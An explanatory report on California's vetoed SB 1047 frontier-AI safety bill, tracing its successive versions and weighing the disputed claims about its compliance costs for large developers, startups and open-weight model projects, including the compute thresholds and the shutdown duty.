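# The dispute over what California's SB 1047 would have cost AI developers, startups and open-source projects

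## What was SB 1047, and who argued about its cost?

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never became law.

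Much of the debate over the bill was about money. Opponents argued that it would burden startups, stifle freely available AI models and drive companies out of California. Supporters replied that it only held a few rich laboratories to promises they had already made. Wiener and the legislature repeatedly rewrote the bill during the debate, so a claim about it that was fair in April could be wrong by September.

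### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output fits the training data. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. SB 1047's main threshold was 10^26 operations. The smallest "computing cluster" under the bill had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second, and at that speed would take about twelve days to reach the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in a staff analysis for its hearing of 18 June, estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the threshold amount.

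Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, often to suit it to a particular task. It can cost far less than the original training. The committee's staff compared a leaked and not wholly reliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words) for the original training of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 tokens at which OpenAI says fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour. The second figure is about one 65-millionth of the first. Lawmakers therefore had to decide when responsibility for a model passes from its original developer to someone who fine-tunes it.

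An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. Most people in the debate called such models "open source". A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once the company publishes the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models appeal to small firms because they can get a capable model without paying to train one.

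### What the final bill required

The enrolled bill that went to Newsom is dated 3 September 2024. Its main duties fell on developers of "covered models". A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which were unaltered copies or copies altered too little to count as new covered models.

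SB 1047 covered "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

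Developers had to do much of the work before training began. They had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification with reasonable cybersecurity that could withstand sophisticated attackers. They also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which critics called the "kill switch". In the final text, this meant stopping the training run and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

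The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, on which most of its other duties depended. The protocol had to describe the protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care and a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to state the conditions for a shutdown and be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could request the full version.

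Further duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything much beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill barred the developer from using or releasing the model.

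From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement of compliance every year, starting within 30 days of the model's release. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, including theft of the model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

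The whistleblower rules barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about breaches of the safety duties or unreasonable risks of critical harm. Reports of such risks were protected even if the rest of the bill did not cover the model. A developer also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who used it every month, and show the reports every quarter to directors who were not involved in the matters reported.

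The last set of duties applied to operators of computing clusters, even if they never trained a model themselves. They had to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, record the customer's business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. They had to repeat the check each time the customer used that much compute again, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut off the resources the customer was using.

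### Twelve versions in seven months

*Bill Texts* (2024), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists twelve versions of SB 1047, dated from 7 February to 3 September. The first, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar threshold and required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. The 16 April version made that determination optional.

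The California Legislature's 5 June text added the $100 million threshold. It also dropped a clause that had covered models below 10^26 operations if developers could expect similar performance from them. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the changes, the commentator Zvi, who supported regulation, called the removal of this clause a severe weakening of the bill. The changes lowered the cost to developers and narrowed the set of models that anyone would have to test.

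The August changes were the broadest. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as responses to industry, academic and open-source critics. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought the changes weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly.

| Version | Provision | Text from that date |
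|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Dollar threshold | None; the test was 10^26 operations or similar performance |
| 7 February | Fine-tuning | No compute line; any modified copy was a "derivative" |
| 7 February | Audits | By third parties only "as appropriate" |
| 7 February | Frontier Model Division | New regulator in the Department of Technology, with power to levy fees |
| 7 February | Perjury | Applied to a developer's certificate that a model lacked hazardous capabilities |
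| 7 February | Standard of care | To escape the main duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities |
| By 8 April | Standard of care | Good-faith errors excused if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and ceased operating the model |
| 16 April | Standard of care | The determination before training became an optional "limited duty exemption" |
| By 16 April | Perjury | Extended to the annual certificate of compliance |
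| 5 June | Dollar threshold | $100 million of compute; similar-performance test gone |
| 5 June | Fine-tuning | A copy stopped being a derivative above 25% of the original compute |
| 5 June | Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance", defined as less than certainty |
| 20 June | Fine-tuning | Line moved to 3 × 10^25 operations, with no dollar floor |
| 20 June | Audits | Mandatory from 1 January 2028 |
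| 20 June | Frontier Model Division | Placed under a new board; could change the compute lines from 2027 |
| 3 July | Fine-tuning | Still 3 × 10^25 operations, with no dollar floor |
| 19 August | Fine-tuning | $10 million floor added |
| 19 August | Audits | State to write binding rules for auditors |
| 19 August | Frontier Model Division | Removed; main tasks passed to the Government Operations Agency |
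| 19 August | Perjury | Removed |
| 19 August | Standard of care | "Reasonable care", the usual test in negligence law |
| 3 September | Audits | Final text: annual, from 1 January 2026 |

Foley & Lardner (2024), writing in July, and Pillsbury both described the fine-tuning clause without a dollar floor. That description was accurate only from 20 June until mid-August. A founder who read either summary in September would have thought the clause applied more broadly than it did.

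The votes were also on different versions of the bill. The Senate first passed it on 21 May by 32 to 1, two weeks before it included the dollar threshold. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved it 8–0 on 18 June, the Judiciary Committee 9–1 on 2 July and the Appropriations Committee 11–3 on 15 August, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2024). The full Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day; the article on the act in Kris Yotam's wiki gives the counts as 48–16 and 30–9. Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine while the text became easier on developers on most of the points in the table. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener carried a new bill, SB 53, in 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

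### The camps

A California bill's "sponsors" are the organisations that propose it and lobby for it, while its author is the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risk from AI; Economic Security California Action, an economic-policy advocacy group; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group on AI policy. Wiener, the bill's author, described it to Fortune (2024) as a "light touch, basic safety bill".

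Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also supported the bill, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The June list of registered supporters also included the state council of the Service Employees union and several small AI companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, offered to support the bill only if the legislature amended it.

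The bill's opponents included Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote for a coalition of trade associations. In April, its news service called the requirements confusing and infeasible and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government (CalChamber, 2024). Chamber of Progress and TechNet, two technology trade groups, also opposed the bill. Some opponents had little connection to AI development, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, so the length of the opposition list is a poor guide to how many firms the bill would have bound.

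Among the large developers, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic took a middle position and proposed amendments, some of which went into the August text. Academics were divided. Bengio supported the bill, while Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, told Fortune that sensible proposals for AI regulation existed but that this was not one of them. Eight of California's 52 members of Congress signed a letter against the bill, citing risks to the state's economy.

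### Four things called "cost"

These people used "cost" to mean at least four different things. The simplest is compliance cost, which is what a developer spends to meet a legal duty, including spending on testing, security, auditors, lawyers and staff to write the protocol. The Chamber of Commerce meant this when it told the Assembly committee that regulatory uncertainty would produce high compliance costs.

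Supporters usually meant only the incremental cost, which is the compliance cost beyond what the developer would have spent without the law. In a letter that TechRepublic quoted, two former OpenAI employees said OpenAI claimed it already did most of what the bill required. The Assembly committee's staff made a similar point about developers' risk assessments. If that is right, the incremental cost could be small even where the total was large.

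The law's cost depends on what a developer would have spent without it. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million a year on safety testing and security, and would need to spend $23 million under the law. The law appears to add $3 million. But if competition would otherwise have pushed the laboratory to cut its spending to $10 million, the law adds $13 million, because it prevents the cut. The supporters' argument therefore holds only to the extent that developers would have kept their voluntary promises, and the former employees themselves doubted the strength of OpenAI's commitments.

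Liability exposure is separate from compliance costs. It is the penalties and damages a developer might face, weighted by how likely they are. The Chamber's letter also listed the two separately, describing exposure as the risk of being held responsible for harmful uses that a developer had failed to foresee and block. A company could have a large exposure even if it spent nothing extra on compliance, and a high maximum penalty could add little to expected cost if courts would almost never impose it.

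Indirect costs fall on people whom the law does not bind. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would jeopardize open-source models that startups and small businesses relied on. Chamber of Progress expected the bill to favour the largest existing models and those built on them, so that fewer new models would appear and the public would have less choice.

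The bill would also have cost the state money. The enrolled version called for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and for yearly regulations and guidance from the Government Operations Agency. It also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though that work would have started only if the legislature funded it. In versions from the spring and into June, the Frontier Model Division could charge developers fees to cover its expenses, which would have added to their compliance costs. The enrolled version didn't let the agency charge such fees, so the state would have covered the expense.

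The confusion between compliance cost and indirect cost did the most damage in the argument over startups. The Assembly committee's staff wrote in June that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", and pointed to the $100 million threshold. Sherman wrote in a letter that startups would suffer. The staff were talking about compliance cost, and the bill's developer duties would not have applied to a startup whose models stayed below the thresholds. Sherman was talking about indirect cost: the same startup might lose a free model it had built its product on, if Meta decided not to publish the next one. These claims could both be true of the same company in the same year. Readers can check the first against the bill's text, but the second depends on what Meta would have done.

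## Would the bill have applied to startups?

Based on figures public in the summer of 2024, SB 1047 would not have applied to any startup as a developer. A startup could later have come under the bill's main test only by spending more than $100 million on computing for a single model. Startups that fine-tuned other companies' models had weaker protection because, from 20 June to 19 August, the fine-tuning test had no minimum dollar amount and the bill allowed a state regulator to change the test's computing threshold starting in 2027. The most detailed letters from supporters and opponents date from those two months.

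### The tests

A newly trained model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required the developer to make a reasonable assessment of the cost using the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training. A company that owned its chips, or got them at a discount, therefore had to price them as if it had rented them at the market rate.

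A model had to meet every condition to be covered, so each condition could only reduce the number of models the bill applied to. Zvi made this point about the compute threshold in *Guide to SB 1047*, noting that it could exempt an expensive model but could never bring a cheap one under the bill.

The bill had a separate test for fine-tuning. Starting with the 20 June version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, whatever the work cost. A July summary by the law firm Orrick (2024) therefore gave a dollar figure for training but none for fine-tuning. The 19 August version added the condition that the fine-tuning compute cost more than $10 million, and the California Legislature kept that condition in the 22 August and enrolled versions.

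The fine-tuning test would have applied only to developers who started from a covered model. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote on 1 July that no publicly released model had been trained with 10^26 operations. A startup that fine-tuned any model released by then would therefore have fallen outside the test, however much it spent.

The August amendment also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The startup doing the fine-tuning had no developer duties either way. The definitions were easy to misread. The legal blog Inside Global Tech described derivatives as copies fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but the text set that number as the upper limit.

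### What 10^26 operations would have cost

Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measured 2024 averages. The chip then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. Reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs about $42 million.

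The result depends only on the price per operation, so a chip twice as fast at twice the rent gives the same answer. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, or $1.44 an hour for the chip in this example, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. At higher prices, any model past the compute threshold also passes the $100 million threshold. At lower prices, a developer can exceed 10^26 operations and still be outside the bill.

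| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of 3 × 10^25 operations | Compute above which a new model met both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | $63 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | $42 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | $30 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | $21 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.48 | $33 million | $10 million | 3 × 10^26 |

NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the investors' national trade association, cited more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised money since 2020. These companies had an interest in the state's AI policy, but very few of them could have trained a covered model. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), Bay Area companies took in more than $27 billion of AI venture funding in 2023, over half the world total. If those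 companies had spent all $27 billion on training runs of 10^26 operations, at $139 million each, they could have paid for fewer than 200 runs, with nothing left for salaries or serving customers.

### Who could change the numbers

| Number | June and July texts | From 19 August |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, from 2027, with the Board of Frontier Models' approval |
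| $100 million | Legislature only, apart from yearly inflation adjustment from 2026 | Same |
| 3 × 10^25 operations | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, from 2027, with the Board's approval |
| $10 million | Not yet in the bill | Legislature only, apart from yearly inflation adjustment from 2026 |

If the regulator adopted no new figures, the original compute lines stayed in force.

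Andreessen Horowitz (2024) overstated the Frontier Model Division's freedom to change the thresholds when it complained, in its 2 August letter to Wiener, that the bill placed no requirements or guardrails on that power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had explained in June that the Division's updates had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to target the models posing the greatest risk. A five-member board supervised the Division. A new model that cost less than $100 million would have remained outside the bill's scope however the Division changed the 10^26 threshold.

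The complaint was much stronger for fine-tuning, because the July text gave the Division no numerical limit. The committee's staff had noted that fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour with perhaps as little as one 65-millionth of the compute used in the original training. That fraction of 10^26 operations is about 1.5 × 10^18, which the chip in the example above would finish in a little over an hour, for about $2. A regulator was unlikely to set the threshold that low, since it would have classed thousands of hobbyists who posed no special risk as developers, but a startup planning for 2027 could rely only on the Division's judgement.

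Large developers and startups also had conflicting interests over the fine-tuning threshold, the amount of compute above which responsibility for a model would have passed to whoever fine-tuned it. The staff doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute. Lowering the threshold would have shifted some of the responsibility from large laboratories to the smaller companies that adapted their models.

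The $10 million floor removed most of this risk. Calvin called it permanent and stressed that no government agency could change it. A later legislature could have changed it, as it could any number in a statute.

### Who counted as a developer

In its broadest claim, Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the law would apply to "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way." The firm pointed out that the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum compute or cost and included copies with changes unrelated to fine-tuning.

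Both observations about the definition were correct, but they did not support the conclusion. The safety duties fell on a "developer", which from 20 June meant a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning with enough compute to meet the separate test. The definition of a derivative determined which copies the original developer had to consider, which mattered greatly to companies that published their weights, but it did not make the people who produced those copies developers. A startup that connected a covered model to its own database, or fine-tuned it on a few thousand customer emails, did not have to write a safety and security protocol or hire an auditor.

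Andreessen Horowitz might have found more support in the bill's earlier 5 June version, which defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. That sounds broad enough to include a startup running a modified copy. But that version also exempted end users and application developers using models from elsewhere, and its main duties applied only to models that were not derivatives. The committee replaced the list of exemptions because it created loopholes. Its staff asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a computing cluster, since the list exempted clusters.

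The August amendments also settled whether fine-tuning by other people counted toward a startup's threshold. A startup might download an open-weight model without knowing how much fine-tuning had already been done. Calvin explained that, under the amended text, a person had obligations only after personally doing the full threshold amount. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop groups from splitting up a large run to avoid the threshold.

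A few startups could have had duties without being developers. One that rented out chips might have had to check its customers' identities, but only if it ran a cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. That would be 250,000 chips at the useful speed in the example above, though the true number would be smaller because chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum in training. A startup working as a contractor for a covered developer would have come under the ban on silencing or punishing whistleblowers. Neither duty supports the claim that the bill would have bound anyone who modified a model.

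### Money raised and models counted

Wiener had said the $100 million threshold would protect startups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the threshold was "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it. As evidence, the firm said that many startups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

A startup could raise more than $100 million without training a model that cost that much. Its funding has to cover salaries, data, offices, experiments and the computing needed to serve customers, usually for more than a year. It also has to cover more than one model, and the bill's test applied to each model separately. If a startup raises $200 million, spends 70% of it on compute and uses half of that compute for its largest model, that model costs $70 million, well below the bill's $100 million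 threshold. With the same proportions, the startup would need to raise more than $285 million to spend $100 million on one model, and nearly $400 million to pay for 10^26 operations at $2 a chip-hour.

Some startups raised that much, so Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill did not exempt companies for being startups. But the firm did not name a startup that had spent $100 million on one model, and its letter did not include training costs for any company in its portfolio.

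Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI systems, the firm counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. There had been none sixteen months earlier. Because training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, the firm predicted that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year".

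This count applied the wrong threshold. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, whereas Epoch's figures measured the whole training of each model. The threshold for whole training was 10^26 operations. Andreessen Horowitz offered no evidence that any of the three models had reached it, so its letter did not show that any of them was covered. The letter also reported that the number of models trained with more than 10^23 operations had grown from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023, but 10^23 is a thousandth of the bill's main threshold.

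The same data also count against the other side, because they suggest that the leading developers were closer to coverage than legislators had reason to think. The committee's staff had written in June that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the threshold amount. If Epoch's figures were right, Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already used at least three-tenths. At growth of 4.1-fold a year, reaching the threshold takes about 20 months from a tenth, but only about 10 months from three-tenths.

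### Moore's law

Andreessen Horowitz argued that Moore's law made it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. The firm compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which defined "supercomputers" by a processing speed that an ordinary smartphone now exceeds.

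For newly trained models the argument is backwards, because cheaper compute would take them out of the bill. If the price of compute halves every two years, the $139 million run of 10^26 operations in the example falls to $100 million in about eleven months, when the bill stops covering it, and to $69 million in two years. A startup with a fixed budget of $50 million would eventually pass 10^26 operations but never $100 million. The inflation adjustment would have raised the dollar threshold further. The committee's staff worried that if models of 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous, the Division could not bring them back under the bill, and the legislature would have to lower the dollar threshold.

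Andreessen Horowitz was right about fine-tuning, however, when it wrote its letter. Like the old export controls, the July text set a compute threshold but no dollar floor. If compute prices halved every two years, crossing 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million in 2024, $21 million in 2026, $10 million in 2028 and $5 million in 2030. The Division could have raised the threshold to keep up, but the bill did not require it to. The dollar floor added in August, 17 days after the letter, resolved the objection.

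In the interview *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that better methods would soon let models trained with far less compute match the abilities of a 10^26 model, so the threshold would expand to cover many more models. This would have been a good objection to the May text, whose similar-performance clause would have covered models trained with less compute each year as algorithms improved. But the 5 June amendments had deleted that clause two weeks before the interview appeared. Without it, better algorithms helped startups stay outside the bill by letting them build capable models with less compute.

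More companies could still have come under the bill over time because they spent more. If compute per model grows 4.1-fold a year while the price of compute falls by about 30%, the cost of a leading model nearly triples each year. A startup would quickly reach the bill's $100 million threshold if it tried to keep pace with the leaders, but might never reach it if it stayed well behind them.

### Y Combinator's letter

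Roughly 140 startups signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. They argued that developers often cannot predict how people will use their models, and that liability for unintended misuse could discourage investment in AI research. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported their warning that "vague language" could "kill California tech".

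The letter claimed that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software" such as Google's search algorithm or a social media recommendation system. Wiener replied that the 10^26 and $100 million conditions made this implausible, and his argument was the stronger one. The bill defined artificial intelligence so broadly that a recommendation system could qualify, but its developer would have had no duties unless the model also passed the thresholds. Courts have much less room to interpret numerical thresholds than a word like "frontier".

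Y Combinator also objected that 10^26 operations was a poor measure of what future models could do. Wiener called this an understandable concern and pointed to the Division's power to change the threshold. That power helped keep the bill aimed at dangerous models, but it also made investors nervous about the fine-tuning threshold.

### What the backers left out

Wiener's assurances to startups went further than the bill's text more than once. At a town hall on 30 May he said "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The version published at the time had no dollar threshold and still contained the clause on similar performance. He announced the $100 million condition at the same event, so he was describing his intention and the next version of the bill. When that version appeared, he said it left startups free to innovate "without any new burdens", as quoted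 in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*.

The 5 June text came close to fulfilling that promise. A copy stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that meant 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or about $35 million at $2 a chip-hour. The text did not make clear whether the original developer's compute then counted towards the fine-tuner's total. If it did, a company could have become responsible for a covered model after spending about a third of the advertised threshold.

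From 20 June a separate fine-tuning test replaced that uncertainty, and it was no longer true that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. Wiener still told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". The bill's text at the time also covered fine-tuning above 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever it cost. Wiener knew this, because elsewhere in the same letter he mentioned developers who "use massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model". The legislature's staff made the same mistake in their June analysis. They wrote that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million, a threshold only the legislature could change, but then described a fine-tuning test that had no dollar figure and that the Division could alter.

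In practice the omission affected nobody in 2024, when no covered model had been released to fine-tune and the work would have cost tens of millions of dollars. But it mattered to founders and investors deciding whether to build on such models in 2027. Even after August the slogan was not strictly true, since fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million could trigger the duties. For a typical startup, though, it made no practical difference whether the threshold for compute spending on one model was $10 million or $100 million.

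Much of the argument over whether the bill applied to startups depends on what "startup" means. The bill's backers treated "large labs" and "startups" as separate groups, and Wiener wrote that the bill reached "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz cited a news article on OpenAI's losses to show that well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on compute, so its "startups" included OpenAI, which Wiener would presumably have called a large lab. The bill could certainly have covered some startups if the word means any young company that depends on investors' money, but if it means a small company with limited funds, the main test excluded them almost by definition.

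### Which expenses counted

Midha complained that nobody knew how to calculate the $100 million. He asked whether it included data purchases, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback, and the cost of a base model that someone else had trained.

The bill's text addressed part of this. The dollar condition covered only the cost of computing power, at cloud prices, and not salaries, data purchases or payments to human raters. This was already true of the 5 June version, which was current when Midha spoke. The separate fine-tuning test, added a day later, largely settled the question of the base model, since anyone who fine-tuned it counted only the compute used for fine-tuning.

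The question about earlier runs was a good one, and the bill left it unresolved. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, may abandon some large runs partway through, and may use one model to generate training data for another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) treats these as open problems for every law that uses such thresholds. It cites the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which left out the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model whose outputs helped train V3.

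Whether a company was covered could depend on whether experiments and failed attempts counted along with the final training run. Suppose a startup uses 8 × 10^25 operations for its final run and 4 × 10^25 for experiments and failed attempts. At $2 a chip-hour, the final run costs $111 million and the rest costs $56 million. If only the final run counts, the bill doesn't cover the model, because the run uses fewer than 10^26 operations. If everything counts, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $167 million, and the model is covered.

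Casper and colleagues would count all the technical work a developer pays for in producing the final system, to prevent companies from hiding most of a project's compute. They would exclude freely available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society, and would let developers use reasonable estimates. They would also make passing either the cost or the compute threshold enough. SB 1047 required both, which gave developers near the thresholds more ways to avoid being covered. In the example, the startup's final run had already passed the cost threshold.

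The uncertainty was therefore a problem for a company planning to spend roughly $80 million to $200 million on a model. Midha's argument that it was a massive burden on small teams fails, because a startup that spent $5 million on compute would have had to miscount by a factor of 20 to be wrong about whether the bill applied.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

SB 1047 never took effect, so no developer had to make the cost assessment and no official list exists of companies that would have met both conditions. Compiling one now would require knowing each model's compute and cost, which outsiders often have to estimate. Even in 2024, Andreessen Horowitz had to rely on an estimate from public information for GPT-4.

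At the growth rate in its letter, 4.1-fold a year, a developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in mid-2024 would have reached about 1.2 × 10^26 by mid-2025 and 5 × 10^26 by mid-2026. If the chip rent in the example fell from $2 to $1 over those two years, the 2025 and 2026 models would have cost about $120 million and $350 million. Both would have met the bill's two conditions, so it would probably have begun to cover the leading developers in 2025. A company that trained with a fifth of the leaders' compute in 2026 would have used about 10^26 operations at a cost of roughly $70 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

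This projection doesn't identify the companies or show how many of them would be startups. It suggests that coverage would have depended on how far a company was behind the leading developers, not on its age or size. A startup that spent almost all its money on one $150 million training run would have had the same duties as Google.

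## What would the bill have meant for open-source projects?

Very few open-source projects could have afforded to train a covered model, so the dispute was mostly over models that richer companies give away. Critics said that the shutdown duty amounted to a ban on open release, that developers would be held responsible for anything strangers did with their published models, and that small projects would lose the free models they built on. Calling the duty a ban was fair when the bill was at its April text, but wrong by September. The bill did make developers partly responsible for other people's copies of their models, though, and small projects could have lost free models if that responsibility stopped a company such as Meta from publishing them.

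### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. A developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so if the requirement covered every copy, the developer could not lawfully have published the model's weights. The dispute was over which copies the bill's definition of "full shutdown" covered.

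| Text | What the developer had to be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 16 April | The model and every copy or derivative held by any "person" |
| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exception for some licensed models |
| 20 June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| 3 September | Training, and covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

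The bill's 16 April text defined "person" to include any individual or company, so on a literal reading the shutdown duty extended to a student's laptop. CalChamber therefore had good grounds that month for telling legislators that the duty would impede open source. Wiener later wrote that he believed the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. That may have been his intention, but the April wording doesn't support that reading.

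The June exception was an attempt to fix this. As MultiState explained, it excluded models that people obtained under a licence the developer did not grant "on a discretionary basis". That would presumably have covered a licence anyone can accept by clicking a button, but might not have covered one granted only to researchers the developer chose. The Chamber called the wording unnecessarily hard to interpret, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced it two weeks later. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the 18 June hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript.

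Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that the new text made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz answered on 2 August that he had misread his own bill. The firm wrote that the condition of developer control applied only to derivatives, so the duty applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it.

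The firm had quoted the bill's definition of a shutdown correctly but ignored its definition of a derivative, which included unmodified copies. Each downloaded copy of a model was therefore a derivative, and the shutdown duty applied to it only if the developer controlled it. The words "a covered model" then referred only to the original on the developer's own machines.

Some doubt remained, because an exact copy of a covered model is also, in a sense, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a court might have put it in both categories. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave words with no effect, and this one would have made "controlled by a developer" meaningless for exact copies. But a company about to spend more than $100 million on a model would have wanted more certainty. The California Legislature's enrolled text made the point clearer by adding "controlled by a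 developer" to covered models too. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which backers of the bill circulated in August, explained that other people's copies of released weights were outside the developer's control, so the shutdown duty did not extend to them.

Andreessen Horowitz also objected that developers would have to put the "kill switch" in every model, because they could not know before training which models the bill would cover. But developers of large models plan their compute in advance, so only a company close to the thresholds would have been unsure. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch like a backdoor in encryption. This would be a serious problem if the switch had to sit inside the published model. The committee's staff had drafted the June amendments so that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware instead. A company could then turn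 off its own servers without adding a backdoor to the model that others download.

The firm also pointed out that startups could suddenly lose a model if the Attorney General obtained an order shutting it down. This was a real risk for startups that used a model through the developer's servers. Startups that had downloaded the weights could have kept running them, so open-weight users would have been better off on this point. As Calvin noted, the August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the named remedies, although a court could still have issued an injunction.

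The cloud companies' own shutdown duty would have applied only to customers using enough compute to train a covered model. A small project running a downloaded model on a few rented chips would have used far less.

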